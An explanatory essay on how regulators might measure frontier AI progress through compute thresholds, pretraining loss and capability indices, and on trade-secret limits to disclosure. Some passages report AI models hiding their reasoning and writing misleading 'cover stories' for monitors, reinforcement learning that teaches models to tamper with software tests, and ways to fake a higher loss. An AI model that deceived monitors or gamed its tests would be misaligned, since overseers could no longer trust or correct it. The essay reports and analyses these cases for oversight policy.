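METR spent eleven weeks studying the progress of one company, Anthropic. No regulator could repeat that at every company before every large training run, so lawmakers want a figure that a developer can report quickly and an official can check. They already use training compute, and OpenAI has proposed adding pretraining loss.

### What a compute threshold measures

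California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. Some of these laws also add a test of the company's size, as does the federal law that ARI proposes, while others don't.

| Rule | Training compute | Test of size |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue, for the fuller duties only |
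| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None |
| ARI's federal proposal | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |

California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, so a developer can't get under the threshold by moving work from pretraining to a later stage. The European threshold leaves more room for judgment. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model above it poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

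Compute has one advantage over any test of a finished model: the developer knows the approximate figure before training begins. An inspector can also estimate it from the number of chips, their useful speed and the length of the run. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, they perform about 7 × 10^25 operations. That would put the model above the European threshold and below the American one.

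### Frontier models below 10^26

Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December. California's law still covers Anthropic, because it applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above that threshold. But a developer must publish a report with a new model only if that model is above the threshold. A company could therefore release the most capable model in the world without having to publish a report on it.

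Anthropic wants lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. That would probably cover the models McCandlish described, but the lower threshold would become outdated too. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^25 next year and less than 10^25 in a little over two years, so lowering the threshold tenfold would keep that capability covered for only about two years.

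On 30 November, four days before McCandlish's disclosure, David Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that this is about 100 times below leading models, which the article puts at roughly 10^27. Rules meant for the most advanced systems would then apply to much weaker ones, and smaller companies would have to pay for safeguards that richer rivals can more easily afford.

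McCandlish's figures undermine the factor of 100, at least for Anthropic. If a frontier Claude model took less than 10^26 operations, it exceeded a threshold of 10^25 by less than a factor of ten and fell below the present American threshold. Sacks may still be right about some of the largest models, because McCandlish spoke only for Anthropic and said "most", so some Claude models may have taken more than 10^26 operations.

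His worry about cost still holds. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. In the earlier example of fixed costs, the required tests, lawyers and security staff came to $20 million a year, so a year of compliance would cost such a start-up more than training the model.

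Legislators could answer most of this objection by pairing the lower threshold with a test of size. If the law covered only developers that had both passed 10^25 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year, the start-up would be exempt and Anthropic would not. Sacks and Anthropic may therefore disagree more about the threshold than about which developers the law should cover. A small company with a dangerous model would still be exempt, as it would be under the present threshold.

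Compute is less useful for ranking developers than for deciding which of them the law should cover. Suppose Northern trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and Southern trains one with 2 × 10^26, but Northern's methods get four times as much from each operation. Northern's model is then as good as one that would have taken Southern 3.2 × 10^26 operations to train. A regulator who compared the raw figures would wrongly put Southern well ahead. To correct the comparison, the regulator would need to know how efficient each company's methods are, which is among their most closely guarded secrets.

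Partly for this reason, a METR staff member who writes as Tenobrus prefers loss to compute as a basis for pacing. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, speaking personally, as arguing that much of the recent acceleration appears to come from getting more out of each operation.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Pretraining loss falls with a better training method or a bigger budget, so it reflects both. OpenAI has tracked it privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the company has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training.

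The table shows some of the figures Pachocki published on 22 November, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and one for GPT-4.5 from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model with that loss gives to the right token.

| Point on the scale | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
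|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small differences in loss compound over a text. On average, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives a 20-token passage of the test code about 16 times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.90 gives it.

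Pachocki wants developers to use loss to compare themselves and to help set common limits. Under his proposal, those limits would hold until monitoring reached a milestone. The Rupture Brief reports that he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 7 December, that "we must establish a stopping point".

Loss suits this purpose because it doesn't reach a maximum, as a benchmark does when models start to answer every question correctly, and calculating it doesn't require timing people on long tasks. It is also available early. Kaplan, who criticises loss as the basis for a limit, calls it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could use that forecast as a warning before reinforcement learning begins.

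A model's loss does not indicate what kind of ability to expect. thezvi reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki could connect a loss of 0.76 with mathematics only after a model had reached it. His range of 0.68 to 0.70 may bring new abilities in mathematics, hacking or biology, or very little, so developers who chose 0.70 as their first limit would largely be guessing.

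### A sudden break in the curve

Cotra and Denain analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data and found that loss has recently fallen much faster. They fitted two connected straight lines, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The two rates imply very different deadlines. Suppose developers agree to stop at 0.70. A developer now at 0.76 would reach that limit in 2.7 years at the earlier rate and in less than five months at the later one. If it needs two years to build adequate monitoring, the limit would not delay it at the earlier rate but would delay it by more than a year and a half at the later one.

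The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, and several explanations for it don't involve a lasting acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI also had far more computing power by then than it had used for earlier models, so it could follow with several larger runs in quick succession. If so, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. gw doesn't regard this as proved, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

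Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible because OpenAI admits its held-out text is small. A small sample makes it more likely that a quirk of the text, such as a few files that newer models happen to predict well, accounts for part of the change.

Two broader indices of capability show no matching break. On 5 December METR offered a tentative explanation in a research note, which it says was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes the main idea: models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time. A model that can work through a problem over thousands of tokens may solve it even if its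 individual predictions are no better than an older model's. If one generation improves mainly at using long outputs and the next mainly at prediction, capability could rise steadily while loss stays flat and then drops.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. That would show how much of the fall came from bigger training runs and how much came from better methods. This matters for regulation because a cap on compute directly restrains only the bigger runs.

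### Why rivals' losses cannot be compared

In his 4 December reply to Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code. The loss levels are therefore not comparable, and Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable, as oaoage explains.

Some code is much easier to predict than other code. Suppose half of Northern's test code consists of routine lines that any model predicts almost perfectly, and Southern has removed such lines from its own test. Two identical models could then have a loss of 0.80 on Northern's test and 1.60 on Southern's. If both models improved equally, Northern's loss might fall by 0.10 while Southern's fell by 0.20, so even a comparison of slopes is only rough unless the test texts are similar.

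The reported loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole file, so that each model's losses on the tokens add up to 900. One tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. The developers would report losses of 0.90 and 1.00 per token, although their models predict the file equally well. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

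thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a new tokenizer that the company introduced with GPT-4o. The standard remedy is to divide the total by the number of bytes in the file instead of the number of tokens. Every model reads the same bytes, so the tokenizer no longer affects the result.

thezvi thinks it is fine if developers' figures are not comparable at first, because the most useful information is how loss changes from one model to the next within a company. That is enough for some rules but not for others. A rule that let each company lower its loss by at most 0.05 a year could use each company's own test, although a company with easy test code would get more real progress out of its allowance. A common ceiling of 0.80 could not work this way at all. Southern could stay above it for years simply by measuring its models on difficult code.

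### Capability that loss does not register

Kaplan's main objection would apply even if every company used the same test. He compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which covers what a model can do after all its training. These are the figures that oaoage reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
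| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of reinforcement learning, a gain that its loss doesn't reflect. The same effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

If developers had agreed on a ceiling of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken it, while o3 would have been free to proceed despite scoring 12 points higher. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) points out that the limit would stop the less capable model first. A regulator who ranked the four models by loss would put GPT-4.5 clearly ahead and see almost no difference between the other three.

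Pachocki acknowledges in his essay that reasoning step by step does not reduce a model's perplexity, and he proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, which makes the choice of those other measurements much more important than Pachocki's essay might suggest.

Loss can mislead even as a measure of how well a model predicts. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that the model with lower perplexity, which is calculated from loss, is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two possible tokens. The first gives the right token a probability of 60 per cent every time, so its best guess is always correct, and its loss is 0.51. The second gives the right token 95 per cent in nine cases out of ten but only 5 per cent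 in the tenth. Its best guess is wrong a tenth of the time, yet its loss is only 0.35 because it is much more confident when it is right.

The effect of a model's confidence on its loss matters less than the effect of reinforcement learning when comparing a large developer's successive models, because better pretraining has usually improved accuracy and confidence together. But a small difference in loss between two companies' models doesn't show much, because one company may simply have built a more confident model.

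### What a limit on loss would encourage

Developers normally want a low loss, but under a ceiling they would want the reported figure to stay high. Kaplan argues, according to 凤凰网科技, that a company could achieve this at almost no cost by changing how it trains a model in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. The format of the test can also change the result.

A developer could make its model look less capable just by mixing random noise into its predictions, so that every correct token received about 10 per cent less probability. The loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of 0.865. The model's first choice of token would hardly ever change, so it would be as useful as before. An expert with full access to the model would probably discover this crude trick, but might not recognise a subtler one, such as leaving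 text that resembles the test out of the training data.

If a ceiling kept companies from improving pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting results in ways its developer did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for passing a software test may learn to tamper with the test. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

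How serious this is depends on what companies would have done without the ceiling. They already have good reason to expand reinforcement learning because it has produced large gains. The ceiling would add to the danger only if it led them to move staff and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which seems likely since the same chips can do both. Limiting a company's total research compute would avoid this problem but bring back the difficulties of measuring compute.

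According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies under a ceiling could use the time to find better ways to train models. Suppose Northern waits at a loss of 0.80 for a year while it improves its monitoring, and meanwhile develops a method that would bring its next model to 0.65. When Northern reaches its milestone and the limit lifts, its loss could fall by 0.15 in one training run. Monitoring that had passed a milestone chosen for models slightly better than 0.80 would then have to cope with a much more capable one. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing on a series of closely spaced limits, with a new milestone at each.

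### Several measures in place of one

On 30 November thezvi complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but had failed to name a concrete alternative. Kaplan did so four days later. According to 凤凰网科技, he would keep pretraining loss and track three other things beside it:

- a model's overall capability after all its training
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research

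Kaplan thinks these measures would fit with Amodei's proposed waiting period. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI, oaoage reports.

A rule could use both measures by covering any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 140. Of the four models in Kaplan's example, it would cover GPT-4.5 because of its loss and o1 and o3 because of their scores, leaving only GPT-4o exempt. If a developer made a model's loss look artificially high, the rule could still cover the model because of its capability score. A rule that averaged the two figures would be weaker, because a developer could offset a high capability score with an inflated loss.

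A capability index combines results on many benchmarks into one scale, but its builders must choose how to space that scale. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares it with IQ. A rise from 85 to 100 and one from 115 to 130 are both 15 points, but they needn't represent the same increase in intelligence. So a regulator can use Anthropic's index to say that o1 is more capable than GPT-4o, but not that the 15.5-point gap between them represents the same difference in capability as a 15.5-point gap between two later models.

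The same post points out that people design benchmarks in response to the models they have. If several new benchmarks test a skill that models have just begun to learn, progress can look sudden, even in an index that combines many tests. The index in Kaplan's example also belongs to Anthropic, and other companies would be unlikely to accept duties that depended on it unless someone independent maintained it and chose the benchmarks.

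Kaplan's list also covers capability more than readiness. The item closest to readiness is a model's ability to evade monitoring, which depends partly on how good the monitoring is. But Pachocki's proposal would let a company pass a limit only when its monitoring had reached a milestone, and neither he nor Kaplan has published a scale for defining one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a possible start. It proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing power, the share of AI research that AI performs, and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents.

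Oversight figures would need careful definition. Suppose that Northern reviews 95 per cent of its agents' actions with an automated monitor that catches half of the harmful ones, while Southern reviews 80 per cent with a monitor that catches nine in ten. If harmful actions are spread evenly across reviewed and unreviewed actions, Northern catches about 48 per cent of them and Southern 72 per cent. A rule based on coverage alone would rate Northern as better prepared. To measure the share of harmful actions each monitor catches, someone would have to test it with a known number of them, and the tests would need to be equally difficult at both companies.

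### A shared test run by a third party

An independent tester could remove many of the obstacles to comparing losses. It would assemble its own collection of code and prose, keep it secret and run it through every developer's pretrained model. If it also measured loss per byte instead of per token, Northern and Southern would have losses on the same scale for the first time.

The collection would need to be broad, because a company that trains mainly on code will do well on a test of code even if its model predicts everything else badly. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023), with colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, built a test called Paloma that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, including the 100 largest communities on Reddit. They did so because a model that predicts one kind of text well does not necessarily predict others well. An international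 scheme would also have to include Chinese and other languages, or it would probably understate the progress of Chinese developers.

Someone would then have to decide how much each kind of text should count. Suppose that Northern has a loss of 0.70 on code and 1.10 on prose, while Southern has 0.80 and 1.00. If the two count equally, the companies tie at 0.90. If code counts for 70 per cent, Northern leads with the lower loss, 0.82 against 0.86. If prose counts for 70 per cent, Southern leads with 0.94 against 0.98. Reporting each result separately would be more honest than reporting a single total, but setting a ceiling would still require a rule for combining them.

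Keeping the text secret would make the test harder to manipulate, because a developer that does not know the text cannot easily avoid training on similar material. Each use could leak the text, so the tester would need to replace it regularly. The tester could keep the scale consistent by running a few older models on both versions. If those models score about 0.05 higher on the new text, it is harder by roughly that amount, and the tester can adjust for the difference. The tester would also have to run the pretrained model itself, or control the computer that does, because a developer that supplied the predictions could add noise to them first.

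A shared test would therefore allow a common ceiling on loss and a rough estimate of the gap between two companies' pretrained models, but it would not measure what reinforcement learning had added. The tester could also give every company's finished models the same tasks and time limits, which would have placed o1 well above GPT-4o. But those tasks become outdated quickly, and some of the most important, such as doing original research, are the hardest to score.

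A test of a model also could not establish whether the company that owns it has adequate security. The tester could examine only the models it knew about. If Southern submitted last year's model and kept a better one for its own research, its results would be comparable with Northern's but would place Southern a year behind its actual position.

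## What firms conceal and what the law lets them withhold

Developers rarely have to announce every model they train. They usually keep several other kinds of information secret too, although OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published some of it.

| Information | What a rival could do with it | What a regulator would need it for |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimate the budget it needs to catch up | Decide whether a law covers the model |
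| Pretraining loss | Judge how far ahead the developer is | Enforce a ceiling or a yearly limit on progress |
| Algorithms | Train a similar model for less | Correct compute figures for efficiency |
| Training data | Buy or collect the same material | Check whether the model has seen dangerous material or the test questions |
| Internal models | Time its own launches, or chase the same capability | Test for dangers before release and check the model's isolation |
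| Use of AI in research | Copy the way of working | Apply a speed limit on self-improvement |

Two of these facts together can reveal more than either does alone. If Northern reports its loss on a shared test, Southern learns how far behind it is. If Northern also reports that training the model took 10^26 operations, and Southern would need 3 × 10^26 to reach the same loss, Southern learns that a method three times as efficient exists and is worth looking for. A regulator would want the same two figures to forecast what Northern could do with a larger budget.

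### Rivals, thieves and investors

Senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have named competition as a reason for secrecy. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "took some consideration" because they would help competitors judge the company's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish said Anthropic redacted material from a METR report because it had commercial value and could help other developers speed up.

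McCandlish's second reason also concerns safety, because a disclosure that speeds up other developers leaves all of them less time for safety work. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason, and outsiders who can't see the information can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

Some information would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how Northern protects its model weights would help a thief plan a break-in, and an attacker might learn from the full results of a biological test which steps the model can help with. Companies have good reason to keep such details from the public, though a regulator may still need them.

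Companies also benefit from looking more advanced than they are, because investors, customers and job applicants prefer a leader, and the announcements they choose to make are often flattering. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Amodei's statement that AI generated about 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, and Altman's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Both may be sincere, but neither lets an outsider work out how fast the company's models are improving. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and US securities law punishes companies that materially mislead investors. That discourages false claims but still leaves a company free to choose many of the true claims it makes. A regulator who relied on public statements could therefore overestimate a developer's progress as easily as underestimate it.

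### Models that only employees use

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published both include unreleased models, which can change the conclusions drawn from them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in Anthropic's rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are added, and the estimated rate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

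The public sometimes learns what an internal model can do from its results. For example, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from work with an unreleased research version of Claude. Mills (2026) gives a more worrying account in *Scoop*, an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their products, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

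Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

The sources are anonymous and the report gives no test results, so readers can't tell how often a model escaped control or how realistic the tests were. But neither company denied the account in the replies Mills printed. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed to the training run the company had delayed to improve security.

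Governments may not tell the public much more. *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026) is a written question and answer in the British Parliament about a reported decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. Reed, an opposition MP, asked whether ministers had discussed the decision with their American counterparts. Elmore, replying for the Foreign Office, did not confirm the pause or say whether they had. He wrote that the AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before deployment. A model that its developer never plans to release might not undergo such a test.

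### Where laws lose sight of internal models

Keeping a model inside the company can make it more dangerous in some ways. As Kwon and Casper explain, companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, change some of it and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

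Kwon and Casper examined how two enacted American laws, one federal bill and the European rules treated such models as of January 2026:

| Rule | Whether it covers internal models | What officials learn about them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, once the company puts a system into service for its own use, unless its sole purpose is scientific research | The company's general safety framework, and serious incidents |
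| California's SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" internal use, which the law does not define | Periodic summaries of risk assessments, and critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Similar summaries and incidents, plus a register of developers |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Enforcement begins only when a company releases the system | Code, data and weights on request, if officials know whom to ask |

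The first difficulty is telling research from use. If Southern's model designs experiments for its next model, Southern might call this research on AI, while a regulator might call it the model's main job. If a law exempts research or covers only extensive use, the company is the first to classify the work, and officials may never hear of it.

Internal models also change without a launch to mark a new version. California expects a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. If Southern updates its model every week, it could produce about 13 versions between summaries. Kwon and Casper found no definition of which changes require a company to report sooner.

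The last difficulty Kwon and Casper describe is that officials need information to know which company to investigate, but often get it only by investigating. A model kept on a company's own servers attracts none of the complaints, press reports and tests by researchers that a product on sale does. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, for which a company must submit plans before starting. California does protect some employees who report dangers, so they can give officials some of the missing information.

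### What counts as a trade secret

Under US federal law, almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

Northern's loss curve could qualify as a trade secret if only staff who have signed confidentiality agreements can see it and rivals would gain from seeing it. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists possible AI trade secrets, from model architecture and training data to research ideas and "knowledge of what does not work". If Northern tried 20 ideas at $10 million each and only one succeeded, a rival that learned which one could save $190 million. Hattingh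 adds that even the fact that a developer has reached or is pursuing a capability might be a trade secret.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue someone who steals a secret or breaks a duty of confidence. It doesn't protect the owner from a rival that discovers the secret independently or works it out from a product, so companies often conceal hints as well as the secret itself. It also doesn't give companies a general right to refuse a regulator. The Act doesn't prohibit lawful government activity, and it lets an employee reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. What a developer may withhold therefore depends mainly on the law that requires the information.

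### California's redaction clause and Europe's duty of confidence

SB 53 lets a frontier developer black out parts of the documents it must publish. It works in three steps:

1. The developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.
2. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow.
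3. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Suppose Northern has a new way of testing whether a model is deceiving its developers. Northern could replace the test's description in its framework with "Details of a test for deception, withheld as a trade secret." Readers would know that the test exists but not whether it is any good. Nobody has to approve the redaction. The attorney general could seek the original in an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate.

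The law still forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Northern's model failed the test, Northern could not black out the result and still claim that the model had passed everything. But the clause on redactions covers only what a company has written down, so a company that leaves a subject out of a document has no redaction to justify. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic report from February 2026, shows how much this can matter. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions, yet the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could not see.

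The EU's AI Act protects companies' secrets mainly after they have been handed over. Developers must prepare technical documentation, including the model's design and training compute, and give it to the European Commission on request. Officials may ask only for what they strictly need and must protect trade secrets and source code. The public gets only a summary of the training material and, under the Code of Practice, summaries of safety documents where these are necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

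Californians can therefore read more of Northern's framework than the Code guarantees to Europeans, but the Commission can more easily see the information behind it. Neither set of rules ensures a full account of a model used only internally. The Code requires a developer to give the Commission a detailed report on a model only when it puts that model on the market.

### Whether redaction can defeat a transparency law

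Hattingh wrote about draft bills in four states two weeks before California enacted SB 53. Like those drafts, the enacted clause has no procedure for contesting a redaction. He expects companies to treat doubtful secrecy claims as valid, because usually only courts test such claims properly. He is more concerned about claims that are valid. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that competitors could reproduce once they knew its basic idea, the developer could lawfully redact the entire description.

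He proposes barring companies from invoking trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. He would also require each company to send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and some state rules on fracking already let officials contest secrecy claims, and California exempts certain health and safety data from trade secret protection.

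His safety-test example gives companies a weak excuse for secrecy, since the public would gain if Southern copied Northern's test. They have a better excuse for withholding information that would help rivals build stronger models. The best evidence of how fast Northern is automating its research may also reveal how Northern does it. Publishing that evidence would inform voters, but also every competitor, including those in countries where American safety rules don't apply. On this view, Northern should show the evidence to officials but not publish it.

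Hattingh anticipates part of that reply, and it leaves his second proposal intact. His exception would still let companies redact information to protect public safety or national security. But this could recreate the problem, because a company could argue that helping rivals go faster endangers public safety. An attorney general would then have to judge whether that was true in each case, which requires some understanding of the secret.

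Waiting could also make stricter laws harder to pass. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled on pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a federal agency. Publishing data that the government had promised to keep secret would be a taking, because Monsanto reasonably expected it to stay secret. The agency could lawfully publish data that Monsanto submitted later without such a promise.

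In 2002 a federal appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists from disclosure, although no official had explicitly promised them secrecy. Hattingh fears that today's generous redaction clauses will lead AI companies to expect the same protection. A legislature could reduce this risk by warning companies now that safety information may become public, or by asking for disclosure in return for a benefit such as protection from some lawsuits.

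### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013 is testing how much a state may force a developer to publish. The law was enacted in 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, its approximate size, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets.

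xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and using terms too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that it would probably win.

That decision left AB 2013 in force but did not settle whether the law is constitutional. A company would have a stronger case if it identified a particular dataset and showed how a rival would profit from knowing about it. To do so, it might have to reveal some of the secret to the court, though judges can seal such evidence.

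Timing matters here, as it did for Monsanto, because AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, and some developers had collected data before they had any warning that they would need to describe it. They can hardly claim that about data collected after 2024. Hattingh thinks states can meet the free-speech objection by asking only for factual information reasonably related to safety. A training-compute figure would fit that description better than a company's opinion of its own risks. Giving the figure only to officials would also weaken the property claim, because a secret retains most of its value if the officials don't disclose it.

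### What METR saw and what the public saw

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, so the two agreed on the terms. Over the eleven weeks, METR saw metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

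Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. In return, METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. The published report includes the high-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

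Readers could therefore see METR's estimate of the speed-up but could not fully check it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. Some much weaker evidence remained, including informal emoji polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR called this very loose evidence and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

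This was still better for readers than redaction under SB 53 would have been, because an outsider who had seen the original said which gaps mattered. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on the redactions in the public version.

An assessor can also notice when the public version sounds more certain than the private one. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed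 the company's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have had less reason to investigate.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law that would require companies to publish safety frameworks, allow "reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information", and forbid companies to lie about following their frameworks. Since November, the dispute has been over which redactions are reasonable. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, strongly suspected that the unredacted METR report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. If Calvin was right, Anthropic decided within a month that figures it had withheld were safe to release.

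On the same day, Anthropic refused to give the full report to a British House of Commons committee. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

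The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied within hours. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show the committee the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He added that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition before public safety. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require the company to provide access.

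## What economic theory says about rivals who hide their position

A subpoena would give Congress Anthropic's evidence, which could then reach Anthropic's rivals through leaks or published hearings. Economists and political scientists have used small mathematical models to examine whether more disclosure would make AI development safer, as people who want it usually assume. These models leave out most of what happens inside a company but make clear what the answer depends on. Other models cover companies that report to a less informed regulator and companies that can choose to stay silent.

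### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

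A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability decide most races, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Every team makes the best choice it can, given what the others do.

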